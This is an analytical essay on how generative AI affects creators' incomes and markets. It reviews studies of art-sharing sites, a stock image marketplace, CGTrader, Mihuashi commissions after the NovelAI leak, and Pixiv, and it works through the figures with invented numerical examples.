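The tool can harm a creator even if she chooses not to use it. Suppose she earned $100 working by hand before it arrived and earns $71 now. Her choice shows only that she prefers working by hand for $71 to using the tool. She has still lost $29, as much as a neighbour who would gladly adopt the tool but can't afford to.

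Reluctant adopters can lose too. Suppose another creator values working by hand at $120. He adopts because he would get $211, compared with $191 if he kept working by hand ($71 in income plus the $120 he values it at). But he used to earn $100 working by hand, which was worth $220 to him in total. He is therefore $9 worse off than before, although his income has more than doubled, so a comparison of incomes alone would wrongly show him as a winner.

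A creator who refuses generative AI simply because she prefers the old way of working has a weak claim to compensation, since nobody compensates a carpenter for disliking power tools. Her claim is stronger if a developer built the tool from her work without asking, and 59 percent of the novelists in the Cambridge survey said they knew this had happened to them. Her refusal also benefits other creators, because total spending in the example is fixed and the $140 she turns down stays with them.

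Some creators who refuse to use AI find buyers who want handmade work. One printmaker told Jiang and colleagues that AI had brought in more customers, and the independent publisher Bluemoose Books plans to put an AI-free stamp on its covers. But only 17 percent of the visual artists felt positive about the future of their careers, and 54 percent thought AI had reduced their income.

It is hard to tell from such surveys how much creators have lost. In PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), about 600 members of a UK photographers' association said their incomes had risen 10 percent over the year, even though most had lost work to AI. Makridis found little sign that US artists in occupations more exposed to AI earned less than other artists up to 2024. But occupational averages mix adopters with non-adopters, so one group's gains could hide the other's losses.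 The more exposed artists' hours also stayed higher through 2024 while a small rise in their earnings faded, so they may have earned less per hour.

### What individual users gain

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing site. They identified about 5,800 users who had adopted text-to-image tools and compared them with other users by difference-in-differences. The average adopter posted about 7 extra works in the first month and 15 in the next. The gain then shrank, and Zhou and Lee estimated that output rose 25 percent overall. After six months, viewers marked adopters' works as favourites about 3 percent of the time, up from 2 percent.

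These results suggest a rough value for *m*, the factor by which adoption multiplies a creator's weighted output. If favourites per view reflected how often buyers choose a work, *m* would be 1.25 × 1.5, or about 1.9. In the 100-creator example with 20 adopters, each non-adopter would then earn $85 and each adopter $160. But favouriting a work is free, so buyers might choose differently.

People may also adopt a tool when they feel inspired and would have posted more anyway. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this and still found the effect. The tools they studied date from 2022 and 2023, so current ones may well have larger effects.

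Adopters' most original subjects became more original over time, but their average subject became less original and their visual styles became more alike. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 creators and found that AI users made a larger number of highly original works than similar non-adopters because they made more works overall. The share of their works that were highly original fell.

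For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran a controlled experiment in which 293 people in the UK, none of them professional authors, each wrote an eight-sentence story for young adults. One group had no AI, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Then 600 other people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

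Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas from AI scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by writers without AI, and 9 percent higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable and publishable they seemed. The less creative writers, whom Doshi and Hauser identified with a word-association test, got nearly all the benefit. Evaluators rated their stories up to 26.6 percent better written, level with those of the most creative writers.

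In the Kenyan trial, researchers randomly gave 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls and poultry farms, either a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. They then asked about revenue and profits four times over two months. On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant. Owners of stronger businesses may have done over 15 percent better, but the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the loss, and it could be due to chance. In the 2024 analysis, neither the owners' gender nor their earlier use of ChatGPT changed the effect.

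### When the tools narrow gaps and when they widen them

Weaker writers gained the most in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, but weaker businesses did worse in the Kenyan study. Both studies used GPT-4, so the tool is unlikely to explain the difference.

The AI gave the short-story writers ideas, and a poor one did little harm because they could ignore it or ask for another. The Kenyan business owners had to decide which advice to follow, and following it could cost them money. In the published paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The paper therefore rejects the 2024 version's explanation that the weaker owners did poorly because they asked for help with harder problems.

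Tools therefore seem to narrow gaps when they supply the skill that weaker users lack, and widen them when users must rely on their own judgment. Anand and Idan's experiment fits this pattern. They also found that giving beginners a simple map of the topics to learn made their results less uneven, so some of this judgment can be taught.

A creator's work involves both execution and judgment. An image generator can draw a competent hand for someone who can't, which should help weaker artists most. Deciding which of 200 generated pictures to sell, or which genre to write in, still takes judgment about quality and the market. I therefore expect the quality of individual works to converge faster than creators' incomes.

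The kind of access may matter too. Zhou, Lee and Gu found that the top tenth of AI users made nearly 35 percent of the most original works before image generators arrived, and a larger share after the release of Midjourney, which users could not modify. Their share had fallen to about 23 percent by the end of 2023, over a year after the release of an open version of Stable Diffusion that anyone could customise. The share made by the top tenth of non-adopters stayed above 30 percent throughout. Users were also gaining experience during this period, so the open model may not explain the whole decline.

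A narrower gap among adopters can also coexist with a wider gap between adopters and everyone else. In Zhou and Lee's data, favourites were more evenly spread among adopters than among non-adopters, but that does not benefit an illustrator who refuses the tools.

### Why individual gains do not add up

In the 100-creator example, multiplying the estimated gain per adopter by the number of adopters overstates the total gain to creators. Every creator earned $100 before adoption. After 20 creators adopt the tool, they earn $214 each and the others earn $71. A difference-in-differences estimate of the gain from adoption is therefore $143 per adopter, or $2,857 for all 20. The adopters actually gained $2,286 in total and the non-adopters lost the same amount, so creators as a group gained nothing.

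The estimate is wrong because the comparison group is part of the same market. The Kenyan trial had less of this problem, because its participants ran many kinds of business across the country, and the researchers found no sign that effects on some owners had spilled over to others. But if every food stall on one street had used the assistant, some of the customers each stall gained might have come from its neighbors.

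Writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did not compete for readers, because readers rated each story separately. Another reason the writers' gains can't simply be added together is that the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower range of stories.

If a reader can choose between two stories, one worth $2 to her and the other $6, she picks the $6 story. If AI makes both stories worth $5 to her, an experiment that averaged ratings would record a gain of 25 percent, because the average value rises from $4 to $5. But the best story available to her is now worth $1 less.

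Similar works also compete more directly. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, writers who handed more of the creative work to AI relied less on personal experience and wrote more fantasy, mystery and science fiction. If many authors moved into the same popular genres, each would compete with more writers for the same readers.

An estimate for a whole market avoids both problems, as when Reimers and Waldfogel valued all the new ebooks together.

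## A stock image marketplace that admitted AI images

Goldberg and Lam also studied a whole market, one of the largest stock image sites, which they do not name. It has nearly half a billion images and videos. They used 1,841 narrow search terms to collect 3.3 million images by about 62,000 sellers, and treated each term as a small market. Goldberg told Waikar that most sellers are individuals or firms of two or three people, although a few firms employ many photographers and produce tens of thousands of images.

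The site announced in December 2022 that it would admit AI images, except in branded and news content, and the change took effect six months later. Sellers must label any image made even partly with AI. Staff and software check uploads, and the site suspends sellers who mislabel their work. Since every image costs the same, sellers can't get a higher price by hiding their use of AI. The split between AI and non-AI images is therefore more reliable here than in the book market, where researchers have to detect AI from the text.

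### Adoption, search and congestion

In Goldberg and Lam's model, each potential seller can make one picture by hand, make one with AI, or stay out. The lower a person's cost of working by hand, the higher their cost of using AI. So when AI gets cheaper, it first attracts people for whom handmade pictures were barely worth making.

Buyers decide whether to search the site at all. Searching takes time, and it is more worthwhile when the site has more pictures and when a typical picture is more likely to suit them. A buyer who searches looks at one random picture and licenses it if it is good enough. (Real buyers scroll through hundreds of thumbnails.) The price never changes, so a seller's income depends on the chance of a sale:

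chance of a sale = (buyers who search ÷ pictures on the site) × chance that a picture suits a buyer

*Congestion* occurs when the number of pictures grows faster than the number of buyers, so each picture is less likely to sell. If the added pictures are bad enough, some buyers also stop searching, and total sales fall.

In an invented example, a site has 1,000 possible buyers and 1,000 possible sellers. The share of buyers who search equals the average chance that a picture suits them plus a quarter of the share of possible sellers who are active. At first, 400 sellers offer handmade pictures, each of which suits 25 percent of buyers. So 35 percent of buyers search (25 + 10), and a quarter of those 350 people find a picture. After AI arrives, the site has 300 handmade and 300 AI pictures.

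| | Buyers who search | Pictures sold | Handmade pictures sold | Average chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 350 | 88 | 88 | 22% |
| AI pictures suit 10% of buyers | 325 | 57 | 41 | 9% |
| AI pictures suit 25% of buyers | 400 | 100 | 50 | 17% |
| AI pictures suit 35% of buyers | 450 | 135 | 56 | 23% |

Sellers of handmade pictures lose sales whether the AI pictures are bad, average or good. The quality of the AI pictures mostly affects everyone else, because bad ones shrink the market and good ones expand it. In the full model, sellers choose how to make their pictures, and if AI becomes cheap and good enough, none of them works by hand.

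On the real site, total sales rose, the average image became less likely to sell, and measured quality rose slightly. Goldberg and Lam conclude that AI images there are at least as appealing as others on average, but that they spread more because of their low cost than their quality. The site therefore falls somewhere between the last two rows of the example.

### What happened to images, sellers and sales

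The estimates in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) differ from those of May 2025, some by a lot. Both sets measure the change in markets open to AI relative to markets closed to it. The 2025 figures apply from the seventh month after the announcement.

| | May 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
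| Active non-AI sellers | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold | +48% | +82% |
| Non-AI images sold | −32% | −28% |

The 2025 increases in new images and sales are better known as 78 percent and 39 percent, the figures given in that version's introduction and repeated in Waikar's article. These are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases when read as percentages. For new images, the difference of 0.786 means multiplying by e^0.786, or about 2.19. That is a rise of 119 percent, the figure Goldberg and Lam give when they discuss their results.

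In the introduction, Goldberg and Lam also mention about 800 fewer non-AI images a month, which seems too low. Elsewhere they estimate a loss of about 6 images a month in each market, which would total nearly 9,000 across the study's 1,445 markets open to AI.

How much the market grew is less certain than how much non-AI sellers lost. Goldberg and Lam know whether an image has sold but not when, so they assume that it sold in its first month. When they instead spread sales over later months, based on a smaller sample that they checked twice, total sales rise by only 13 percent and non-AI sales fall by 34 percent. That would mean that of every 47 AI images sold, 13 expanded the market and 34 replaced non-AI sales. The 2026 figures instead imply that about three-quarters of AI sales came from expansion. In most of the estimates, non-AI sales fall by between 28 and 41 percent.

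### Why each image sells less often while quality rises

The 2025 version estimates that in the markets open to AI, the share of new images that sold fell by about 5 percentage points from 24 percent, or roughly a fifth. It fell because the number of new images more than doubled while sales grew by about half.

Non-AI images also became less likely to sell, by nearly 6 points, even though photographers were uploading fewer of them. If sales had fallen only because there were fewer photographs to buy, the remaining ones should have sold at least as often as before. Their quality had not dropped, so Goldberg and Lam take the lower rate as strong evidence that buyers switched to AI images.

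The study measures quality with a computer model trained on images from before the change to predict, from what a picture shows, whether it would sell. The model scores an image that sold above one that didn't about 72 percent of the time. The average score of new images rose by 0.45 from a base of 49.4, or about 1 percent, although the figure in the introduction is 2 percent. The score of non-AI images rose by only about 0.2 percent. The 2026 version, which uses new measures, reports gains of 10 percent overall and 2 percent for non-AI images.

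Goldberg and Lam think that the average for non-AI images rose mostly because the weakest sellers left.

But Goldberg and Lam infer that some of the sellers who left had a meaningful share of sales, because the market for non-AI images became more concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures market concentration by adding up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, rose by about 540 points among non-AI images, from an average of around 1,400. Buyers who want only non-AI images now depend on fewer sellers.

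The evidence on variety has weakened. The 2025 paper's introduction says that variety rose by 28 to 35 percent, but its detailed results show new images only 2.8 to 3.5 percent further from the typical older image. The discrepancy is probably due to a misplaced decimal point. By 2026 Goldberg was reporting that AI images are very similar to each other in content, which may limit their value to buyers, while makers of non-AI images have moved into niches.

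### Sellers who left before the AI images came

Many non-AI sellers stopped uploading before the new rule took effect. In the first six months after the announcement, the number of active non-AI sellers fell by about 16 percent, their uploads by 14 percent and their sales by 13 percent. So most of the eventual fall in sellers and uploads came before the site officially admitted AI images, but less than half of the fall in sales did.

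The announcement may have discouraged them. One seller asked on a forum how anyone could compete with somebody who generates a hundred images without effort. Goldberg and Lam found no posts from people saying they were leaving, but sellers didn't post about leaving at other times either. In the model, sales also fall because buyers have less reason to search a site with fewer new pictures.

Some customers may also have started making generic pictures with outside tools. If so, part of the loss that Goldberg and Lam attribute to the site's policy would have happened without it.

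### Signed releases and niche subjects

The site requires a *model release*, a signed document allowing the use of a person's likeness, for any image that shows a recognisable person. An AI image of a person can cause trouble under this rule because the invented face may resemble someone real. But photographers have to hire models, so AI saves them more money on pictures of people than on pictures of fruit.

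Goldberg and Lam divided the markets into those that mainly showed people and those that did not, and separately into small and large ones, with the line at 374 images. These percentages convert their 2025 estimates:

| Type of market | New images | Non-AI sellers | Images sold | Non-AI images sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +145% | −20% | +59% | −32% |
| Other subjects | +87% | −24% | +33% | −31% |
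| Small | +163% | −18% | +63% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |

Fewer non-AI sellers left the markets for pictures of people than left other markets, and Goldberg and Lam suggest that releases helped them set their work apart. A photographer with a signed release can assure a client that nobody will object to the use of the face in an advertisement. Releases seem to have kept photographers on the site without protecting their incomes. AI images entered these markets faster than the others, and non-AI sales fell by just as much. Because more non-AI sellers stayed to share those sales, each sold about 15 percent less, compared with about 8 percent less in other markets. The release rule was the same for everyone throughout, so the study can't separate its effect from other differences between pictures of people and pictures of things.

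According to the abstract of the 2025 version, niche markets are particularly at risk. AI images did make up a larger share of new images in small markets, about two-thirds compared with about three-fifths in large ones. But non-AI sellers lost fewer sales in small markets, probably because buyers there had had trouble finding what they wanted, so AI images could add more sales without replacing as many. A non-AI image's chance of selling did fall further in small markets, by 7 points instead of 4, because uploads of non-AI images dropped less there.

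### Who gained and who lost

Buyers probably gained the most, because they had more images to choose from at the same price and licensed more of them. How much they gained depends on how different the new images are, and Goldberg and Lam do not attempt a full estimate of welfare.

They conclude that the platform gained too, because it attracted new buyers and sellers. That is plausible, but they could not see its revenue. If existing subscribers used more of their monthly allowance, the site would owe more in royalties without collecting more in fees. The site also had to check far more uploads, and one seller wrote on a forum that it had hired many moderators to do this.

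Sellers as a group received more money if most images that sell do so only once, which seems likely. It is unclear whether the typical seller did better. The 2025 estimates imply that sales per active seller fell by about a fifth, because the number of sellers grew faster than sales, whereas the 2026 estimates imply that they rose by about a quarter. Neither calculation subtracts costs, and the study has no data on hours, expenses or profits. A newcomer who spends ten minutes on each image may make a good profit from sales that would not cover a photographer's travel. The study also excludes payments for training data, such as those from Shutterstock's Contributor Fund.

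Non-AI sellers lost out, and those who stayed may also have lost some income. But some of those who disappeared may have switched to AI, so the estimates may overstate how many people were harmed.

The findings are also relevant to copyright. When American courts decide whether copying a work is *fair use*, which needs no permission, they consider whether the new use harms the market for the original. Goldberg and Lam think their results support copyright owners on this point. Although the results show that AI images compete with photographs in general, they can't show that training on a particular photographer's work caused that photographer's loss. Images from a generator trained entirely on licensed pictures might compete just as much.

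### Stock images after the study

Goldberg and Lam follow the site for about 18 months after the announcement, and the stock image business has since become harder. Getty Images, which also owns iStock, had 10 percent fewer paying customers in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Subscription Insider. Its revenue from creative images, the kind that advertisers use, fell 2.6 percent, while revenue from editorial images rose 9.2 percent. This fits the idea that AI competes less with pictures of real events, although a football World Cup that summer probably helped editorial sales.

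Getty filed for bankruptcy in October. Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that mentions both heavy debt and competition from AI imagery. Stout's *Getty Images Chapter 11* puts debt and legal bills first but also describes AI as eroding profit margins. The bankruptcy is therefore not a measure of what AI did to photographers.

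iStock has taken the opposite approach to the site in the study and promises that humans made every image in its library. As Juniper (2026), in *“Always AI-free” says iStock*, points out, it also encourages customers to change those images with its own AI tools. The promise could help non-adopters find buyers who care how a picture was made, but it doesn't stop a customer from using AI to replace half of the picture.

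### Buyers of 3D models

Demand looks very different on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models of objects and characters that architects, game designers and film-makers use in their own work. It began to admit AI-made models around the middle of 2025, according to *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026). CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026) reports that these made up 17.6 percent of uploads from June 2025 to May 2026, but only 2.6 percent of purchases and 1.1 percent of revenue.

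The shares imply that an AI-made model sold for about 40 percent of the price of other models. In a survey of CGTrader's buyers, 20 percent had tried AI-made models and found them not good enough, 7 percent used them only with heavy editing, and 5 percent said they worked well. CGTrader's chief executive, Dalia Lasaite, told Rogelberg that its buyers come for high quality and so tend to prefer models made by people.

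The two markets may differ partly because a stock picture only has to look right, while a 3D model also has to work. A game developer may need to animate the model, and a 3D printer needs a closed surface without gaps. Image generators were also more advanced than 3D generators when each marketplace opened to AI.

Pricing may matter too. Unlike the stock image site, CGTrader has no uniform price, so skilled makers can charge more for good work. Models with high quality ratings brought in about 65 percent of revenue in the main 3D category, almost the same share as the year before. Prices fell most for the lowest-rated models.

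CGTrader's figures also differ from Goldberg and Lam's estimates because they give AI's share of a total, which doesn't show what people would have sold without AI. The comparison between uploads and purchases is unfair to AI, because buyers can choose from more than two million models, most of which people made before the site allowed AI models. And if buyers avoid models with an AI label, some sellers will leave the label off, so some AI sales would be counted as human ones.

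CGTrader is not a neutral source either, because it depends on designers to supply its models. Its report advises them to compete on quality. CGPress' *Artists report sales of 3D models are falling* (2026) gives a less optimistic picture, describing artists' accounts of large drops in sales at CGTrader and its competitor TurboSquid.

The company's numbers partly support these artists. Purchases rose by 5.1 percent, but the number of models on offer rose by 18.5 percent and the average price fell by 9.7 percent. If that is the average price of models sold, total spending fell by about 5 percent and spending per listed model by about 20 percent. AI-made models earned too little to explain this directly, and more than four-fifths of uploads did not count as AI-made. So most of the dilution at CGTrader probably came from other human designers, although cheap AI-made models may have pushed prices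 down in categories that are easy to flood, such as furniture and food.

Buyers' reluctance may not last. AI images rose from about 1 percent to 3.5 percent of purchases during the year, and they made up 24 percent of uploads in the final month.

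## One anime image generator, two markets: commissions in China and posts on Pixiv

Illustrators who draw in the style of Japanese animation had almost no warning before AI images arrived, while sellers on the stock image site had six months to prepare. In the first week of October 2022, an American company launched a generator built for the illustrators' genre, and three days later hackers made it free to anyone who could run it. Two groups of researchers have studied the effects. Orders and spending grew on a Chinese site where people pay artists to draw characters. On Pixiv, where illustrators post drawings for anyone to view, those who worked without AI posted less and attracted less attention.

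### The launch and the leak

NovelAI began in 2021 as a subscription service for writing stories with AI. Its owner, Anlatan, added an image generator on 3 October 2022 (announcement reprinted in Dataconomy, 2022). A subscriber could make about 200 pictures for $10 a month, or 5 cents each, and an unlimited number for $25. Each picture took a few seconds.

Anlatan built its generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open image model, on anime pictures from Danbooru. Users of that site repost other people's art, much of it from Pixiv and Twitter. Many of the illustrators who later had to compete with the generator had therefore probably supplied its training data without being asked.

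On 6 October hackers broke into NovelAI's server and released the model and its training code. Anyone with a powerful enough computer could then make the same pictures without paying. The company, Anlatan, tried to have copies removed, and complained in a notice to GitHub, a code-sharing site, that it had caught the same user distributing its model a second time.

The leak mattered most in China, which had no image generator of its own. According to Zhang and colleagues, policy restrictions, language and payment problems kept people there from using foreign services. The leaked model needed no account or foreign bank card, and tutorials soon spread across Chinese social media. People had a little access before October, because Stable Diffusion was already open and, as Nieman Lab reported that year, anyone with the skill could train it on whatever pictures they liked. But judging by searches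 for AI painting on Baidu, China's largest search engine, few people in China seem to have paid attention to such tools until the leak.

### Cheaper and more numerous commissions

Zhang and colleagues studied Mihuashi, a leading Chinese site for commissioning art. A buyer posts an order with a category, a description and a budget range, such as 50 to 200 yuan. Artists apply, the buyer chooses one and pays when the work is finished, and the site keeps 5 percent.

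The data cover 197,068 orders from January 2022 to February 2023. The main comparison uses two of the site's 13 categories, which held about 15,600 of those orders, based on the paper's weekly averages. One is *tachie*, full-body standing drawings of a character, which NovelAI's model was good at. The other is wallpaper, such as the background for a streamer's channel, which Zhang and colleagues thought the model could not do well. Across both categories, the minimum budget averaged about 747 yuan, or $107, per order.

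According to the paper's abstract, the average price of character art fell 64 percent, orders rose 121 percent and revenue rose 56 percent. These can't all be ordinary percentage changes, because a 64 percent fall in price and a 121 percent rise in orders would leave revenue at 0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80 of its old level, a fall of 20 percent.

The regression results explain the conflict. Like some of Goldberg and Lam's figures, they are differences in logarithms: −0.643 for price, 1.21 for orders and 0.567 for revenue. The first two add up to the third, as they should, because revenue is price times quantity. Converted to percentages, the price fell by 47 percent, orders rose by 235 percent and revenue rose by 76 percent. The table converts the other estimates in the same way.

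| Character art orders | Average price | Number of orders | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders, as stated in the abstract | −64% | +121% | +56% |
| All orders, converted | −47% | +235% | +76% |
| Completed orders only | −39% | +223% | +97% |
| Personal orders | −63% | 19 times as many | 7 times as much |
| Commercial orders | −9% | +48% | +34% |

Personal orders are for the buyer's own use, while commercial orders include the right to use the drawing in business. By these estimates, personal orders rose from roughly a tenth of character art orders to more than half. Zhang and colleagues describe commercial orders as relatively stable, but these orders brought in about a third of the extra revenue.

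The free generator led people to place more paid orders. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it met demand from people who previously couldn't afford an artist. Someone with a small budget could now find an artist willing to touch up a generated picture. Commissions also involve rounds of corrections, and the generators of 2022 were bad at changing one detail while leaving the rest alone. Commercial buyers wanted more intricate work and may have worried about copyright. These explanations are plausible, but the study has no data on how the artists made their pictures.

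The size of the effect is uncertain. The price is the lower end of the buyer's posted budget, and the upper end was on average more than two and a half times as high. Only about a third of the posted orders ended in a finished work. The comparison also relies on only one other category, wallpapers. If some buyers generated wallpapers instead of ordering them, or if wallpaper artists moved into character art, the study overstates the growth.

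Zhang and colleagues call all their effects statistically significant, and the standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in their main results are practically zero. They compared only two categories, and in that case their formula gives zero whatever the data, so it can't show how reliable the estimates are. The jump in orders is so large that some growth is very likely, but the decimal places in the estimate mean little.

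### What a halved price does to an artist

In an invented example, 100 artists each draw one character a month for $100, and each drawing takes 10 hours. After the leak, buyers place 335 orders at an average of about $53, and total spending rises from $10,000 to about $17,600.

If every order now pays $53, an artist who still takes 10 hours per drawing earns $5.30 an hour instead of $10. To earn $100 a month again, she needs nearly two orders and 19 hours of work. With an equal share of all the orders, she earns $176 but works 33 hours. An adopter who needs only three hours per drawing earns the same $176 in 10 hours. The 76 percent rise in revenue therefore benefits the adopter but may leave the other artist worse off, because her hourly pay has nearly halved. To keep her old hourly rate, an artist has to cut her time per drawing to about 5.3 hours.

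The average price can also fall without any artist taking a pay cut. For example, the 100 original buyers might still pay $100 each while 235 new buyers pay about $32 each. An artist who works by hand could then keep her old client, ignore the $32 jobs and earn as much as before.

The study's data can't separate these two cases, because they cover average budgets and not what a given artist charges for a given kind of drawing. The small fall in commercial prices suggests that commercial work was closer to the second case. The average is especially uninformative for personal orders. There were about 18 new orders for each old one, so the average would have dropped by about the same amount whether or not the old buyers kept paying the old price.

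### Incumbents who may or may not use AI

Artists who had registered on Mihuashi before October 2022 won 97 percent of completed orders and 98 percent of the revenue after the leak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that newcomers with generators did not take the market from "genuine human creators", and that artists should embrace the tools.

The data do not fully support the first conclusion. Artists are classified as incumbents by when they opened an account, so an incumbent who registered in 2019 may have begun generating pictures in November 2022. It is also unsurprising that newcomers gained little within five months, because Mihuashi reviews artists before certifying them and buyers tend to pick people with a portfolio and a following.

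The advice to embrace AI doesn't follow either, because the study doesn't compare adopters with non-adopters. Suppose 20 of the 100 artists in the example adopted AI. With total spending at $17,600, if the adopters' earnings rose from $100 to about $480 each, the other 80 could still earn $100 each. If the adopters earned more than that, the non-adopters lost income. Both outcomes are consistent with incumbents winning nearly every order.

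A more recent study of the same community shows how hard it is to find out who uses AI. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 participants in Chinese anime commissions on Mihuashi and elsewhere. The community strongly discourages AI and expects artists to oppose it publicly. Buyers pay extra for drawings they believe a person made, and many suspect that artists secretly use AI.

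Some of these disputes end in an *AI duidu*, a livestreamed drawing bet. The accuser and the accused artist each deposit money with an intermediary, usually two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a subject that the accuser often reveals only once the stream has begun. Experienced artists and buyers watch and vote on whether the disputed picture was AI-made. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided it was.

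The test mainly catches people who can't draw as well as their pictures suggest. One interviewee pointed out that a skilled artist who used AI to save time could redraw the picture by hand. An established artist who adopts AI this way works faster than her rivals and still charges the price of handmade work.

This suspicion also harms artists who don't use AI. Streams usually lasted two hours, but some ran overnight, and one accused artist drew for four hours after a full working day. Accusers won most of the bets, and one interviewee estimated that perhaps ten or twenty artists had ever cleared themselves. Another thought that artists with nothing to hide were less likely to be challenged. Interviewees also described keeping sketches and recordings in case they needed them. The interviews covered seventeen people, only three of them accused artists, so they can't show how common any of this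 is. But they do show that buyers' preference for human work helps artists who don't use AI only to the extent that they can prove they don't.

### Illustrators against comic artists on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues could see much more clearly who used AI, because Pixiv requires creators to mark AI-generated posts, runs its own detection software and lets users report suspicious pictures. Their data cover the whole site, with about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before NovelAI's launch.

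Fewer than 0.5 percent of these incumbents went on to post mainly AI-generated work. This is a minimum estimate of adoption, because it leaves out anyone who used a generator for a rough sketch and drew the final picture by hand. Most AI posts came from people who joined after the launch. The average newcomer posting AI illustrations uploaded 15 a month, compared with 1.6 for the average incumbent illustrator. In November 2022, AI accounted for about 22 percent of new illustrations on the site.

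Kim and colleagues used comics as the comparison group, where only 4 percent of posts were AI-generated. A comic character needs the same hair and clothes from panel to panel, but the 2022 generator changed such details each time, even with the same description. In the paper's example, two pictures of one character playing a guitar show different guitar parts and different shirts.

Before October 2022, uploads by illustrators and comic artists moved in parallel. Kim and colleagues estimate that over the next six months, illustrators' uploads fell by about 10 percent relative to comic artists'.

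| Group of illustrators | Change in uploads |
|---|---|
| All | −10.1% |
| Non-commercial | −9.4% |
| Commercial | −14.3% |
| Top 1 percent by earlier output | about −15% |
| Between the top 1 percent and the middle | −7% to −10% |
| Bottom half by earlier output | +7% |

A commercial creator here is someone who linked to a shop or a paid subscription in more than half of their posts, which only 2.3 percent of illustrators did. They are the people most likely to depend on drawing for money. The estimated 14.3 percent fall in commercial illustrators' uploads is relative to commercial comic artists, whose uploads rose by about 12 percent compared with those of other comic artists. Together, the estimates imply that commercial illustrators' uploads held up slightly better than other illustrators' did, though the evidence for a difference between these two groups is fairly weak. The 14.3 percent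 figure is right only if commercial illustrators would otherwise have shared in the rise that commercial comic artists had.

The pattern by output is clearer. Illustrators in the top 1 percent, who had been uploading about 12 or more works a month, cut back the most. Kim and colleagues infer that earlier studies, which followed prominent creators and found falls of 21 to 38 percent, overstate the effect on creators in general. That seems likely, although Kim and colleagues ranked people by how much they posted, not by how popular they were.

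The increase among the bottom half, people who posted about once a month or less, is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI may have helped less experienced illustrators with sketches and details. Some of the apparent increase could also come from people leaving, because the data include a creator only from the first month in which she posts to the last. An illustrator who posts in July 2022 and again in March 2023 has seven empty months in between. If she gives up after July instead, those months aren't counted, and the average for everyone who remains goes up.

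For the same reason, the 10 percent estimate of crowding out reflects illustrators who posted less often but largely misses those who stopped altogether. If more illustrators than comic artists quit, the true loss of handmade work was larger. Using comic artists as the comparison group probably lowers the estimate further, since about a fifth of them also posted a lot of illustrations.

### Less attention for each picture

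Pixiv viewers can bookmark a post to save it to their collection. Kim and colleagues had the date of each bookmark, so they could count how many each picture received per month. After the launch, bookmarks per illustration fell by 28 to 32 percent relative to comics.

Bookmarks matter for income because illustrators use Pixiv to attract followers, some of whom later pay for a monthly subscription, request a drawing or buy a printed book. The study has no data on those payments, so it can't show how much income a lost bookmark costs an illustrator.

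The loss seems too large for dilution alone to explain. Suppose viewers give a fixed number of bookmarks, and 22 percent of new illustrations are AI-generated. In their first three months, AI illustrations by incumbents received about 63 bookmarks a month and handmade ones about 75. If all AI illustrations did that well, they would take about 19 percent of the bookmarks. Newcomers without followers probably did worse, which would make the loss from dilution even smaller.

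Some of the remaining gap may be there because viewers tired of scrolling past AI illustrations spent more time on comics, the comparison group. That would raise comics' bookmarks and make illustrations look worse by comparison. Or illustrations may have become less interesting to browse, so that viewers bookmarked fewer of them in total. This would resemble Goldberg and Lam's model, in which some buyers stop searching when bad pictures crowd a site.

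The loss also doesn't line up exactly with the launch, since illustrations had already lost some ground to comics in the two months before. Kim and colleagues attribute this early loss to the hundredth Comic Market, a huge Tokyo fair for self-published work, which took place that August and probably led comic artists to advertise.

### Franchises full of AI pictures

Most posts on Pixiv are fan art of characters from existing games, comics and animated series. Kim and colleagues sorted posts into 56 franchises with many illustrators, such as Pokémon, plus a group for original work and one for everything else. For each category, they divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it.

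The ratio was highest for the video game Genshin Impact and second highest for original work, so artists could not avoid AI by inventing their own characters. Detective Conan and Jujutsu Kaisen had almost no AI posts. Kim and colleagues mention possible reasons for the variation, including how many pictures were available for training, how strictly the owner enforces its copyright, and whether anyone had built a model specialised in that franchise.

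Illustrators lost more bookmarks in franchises with more AI pictures. By the study's estimates, bookmarks per picture fell about 45 percent more in a franchise where AI posts reached half the earlier volume of illustrations than in one with no AI posts. Uploads fell only about 7 percent more, and that difference could be due to chance.

These differences help separate competition from protest. Some illustrators probably posted less because they objected to AI training or to the site's attitude. *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators on Lofter, a Chinese site, became less active after it launched its own generator, while those on another Chinese site became more active after it banned AI art. But viewers have no reason to bookmark fewer Genshin Impact drawings because illustrators are angry, so the loss of bookmarks looks much more like competition.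 Competition and protest could both explain the weaker result for uploads.

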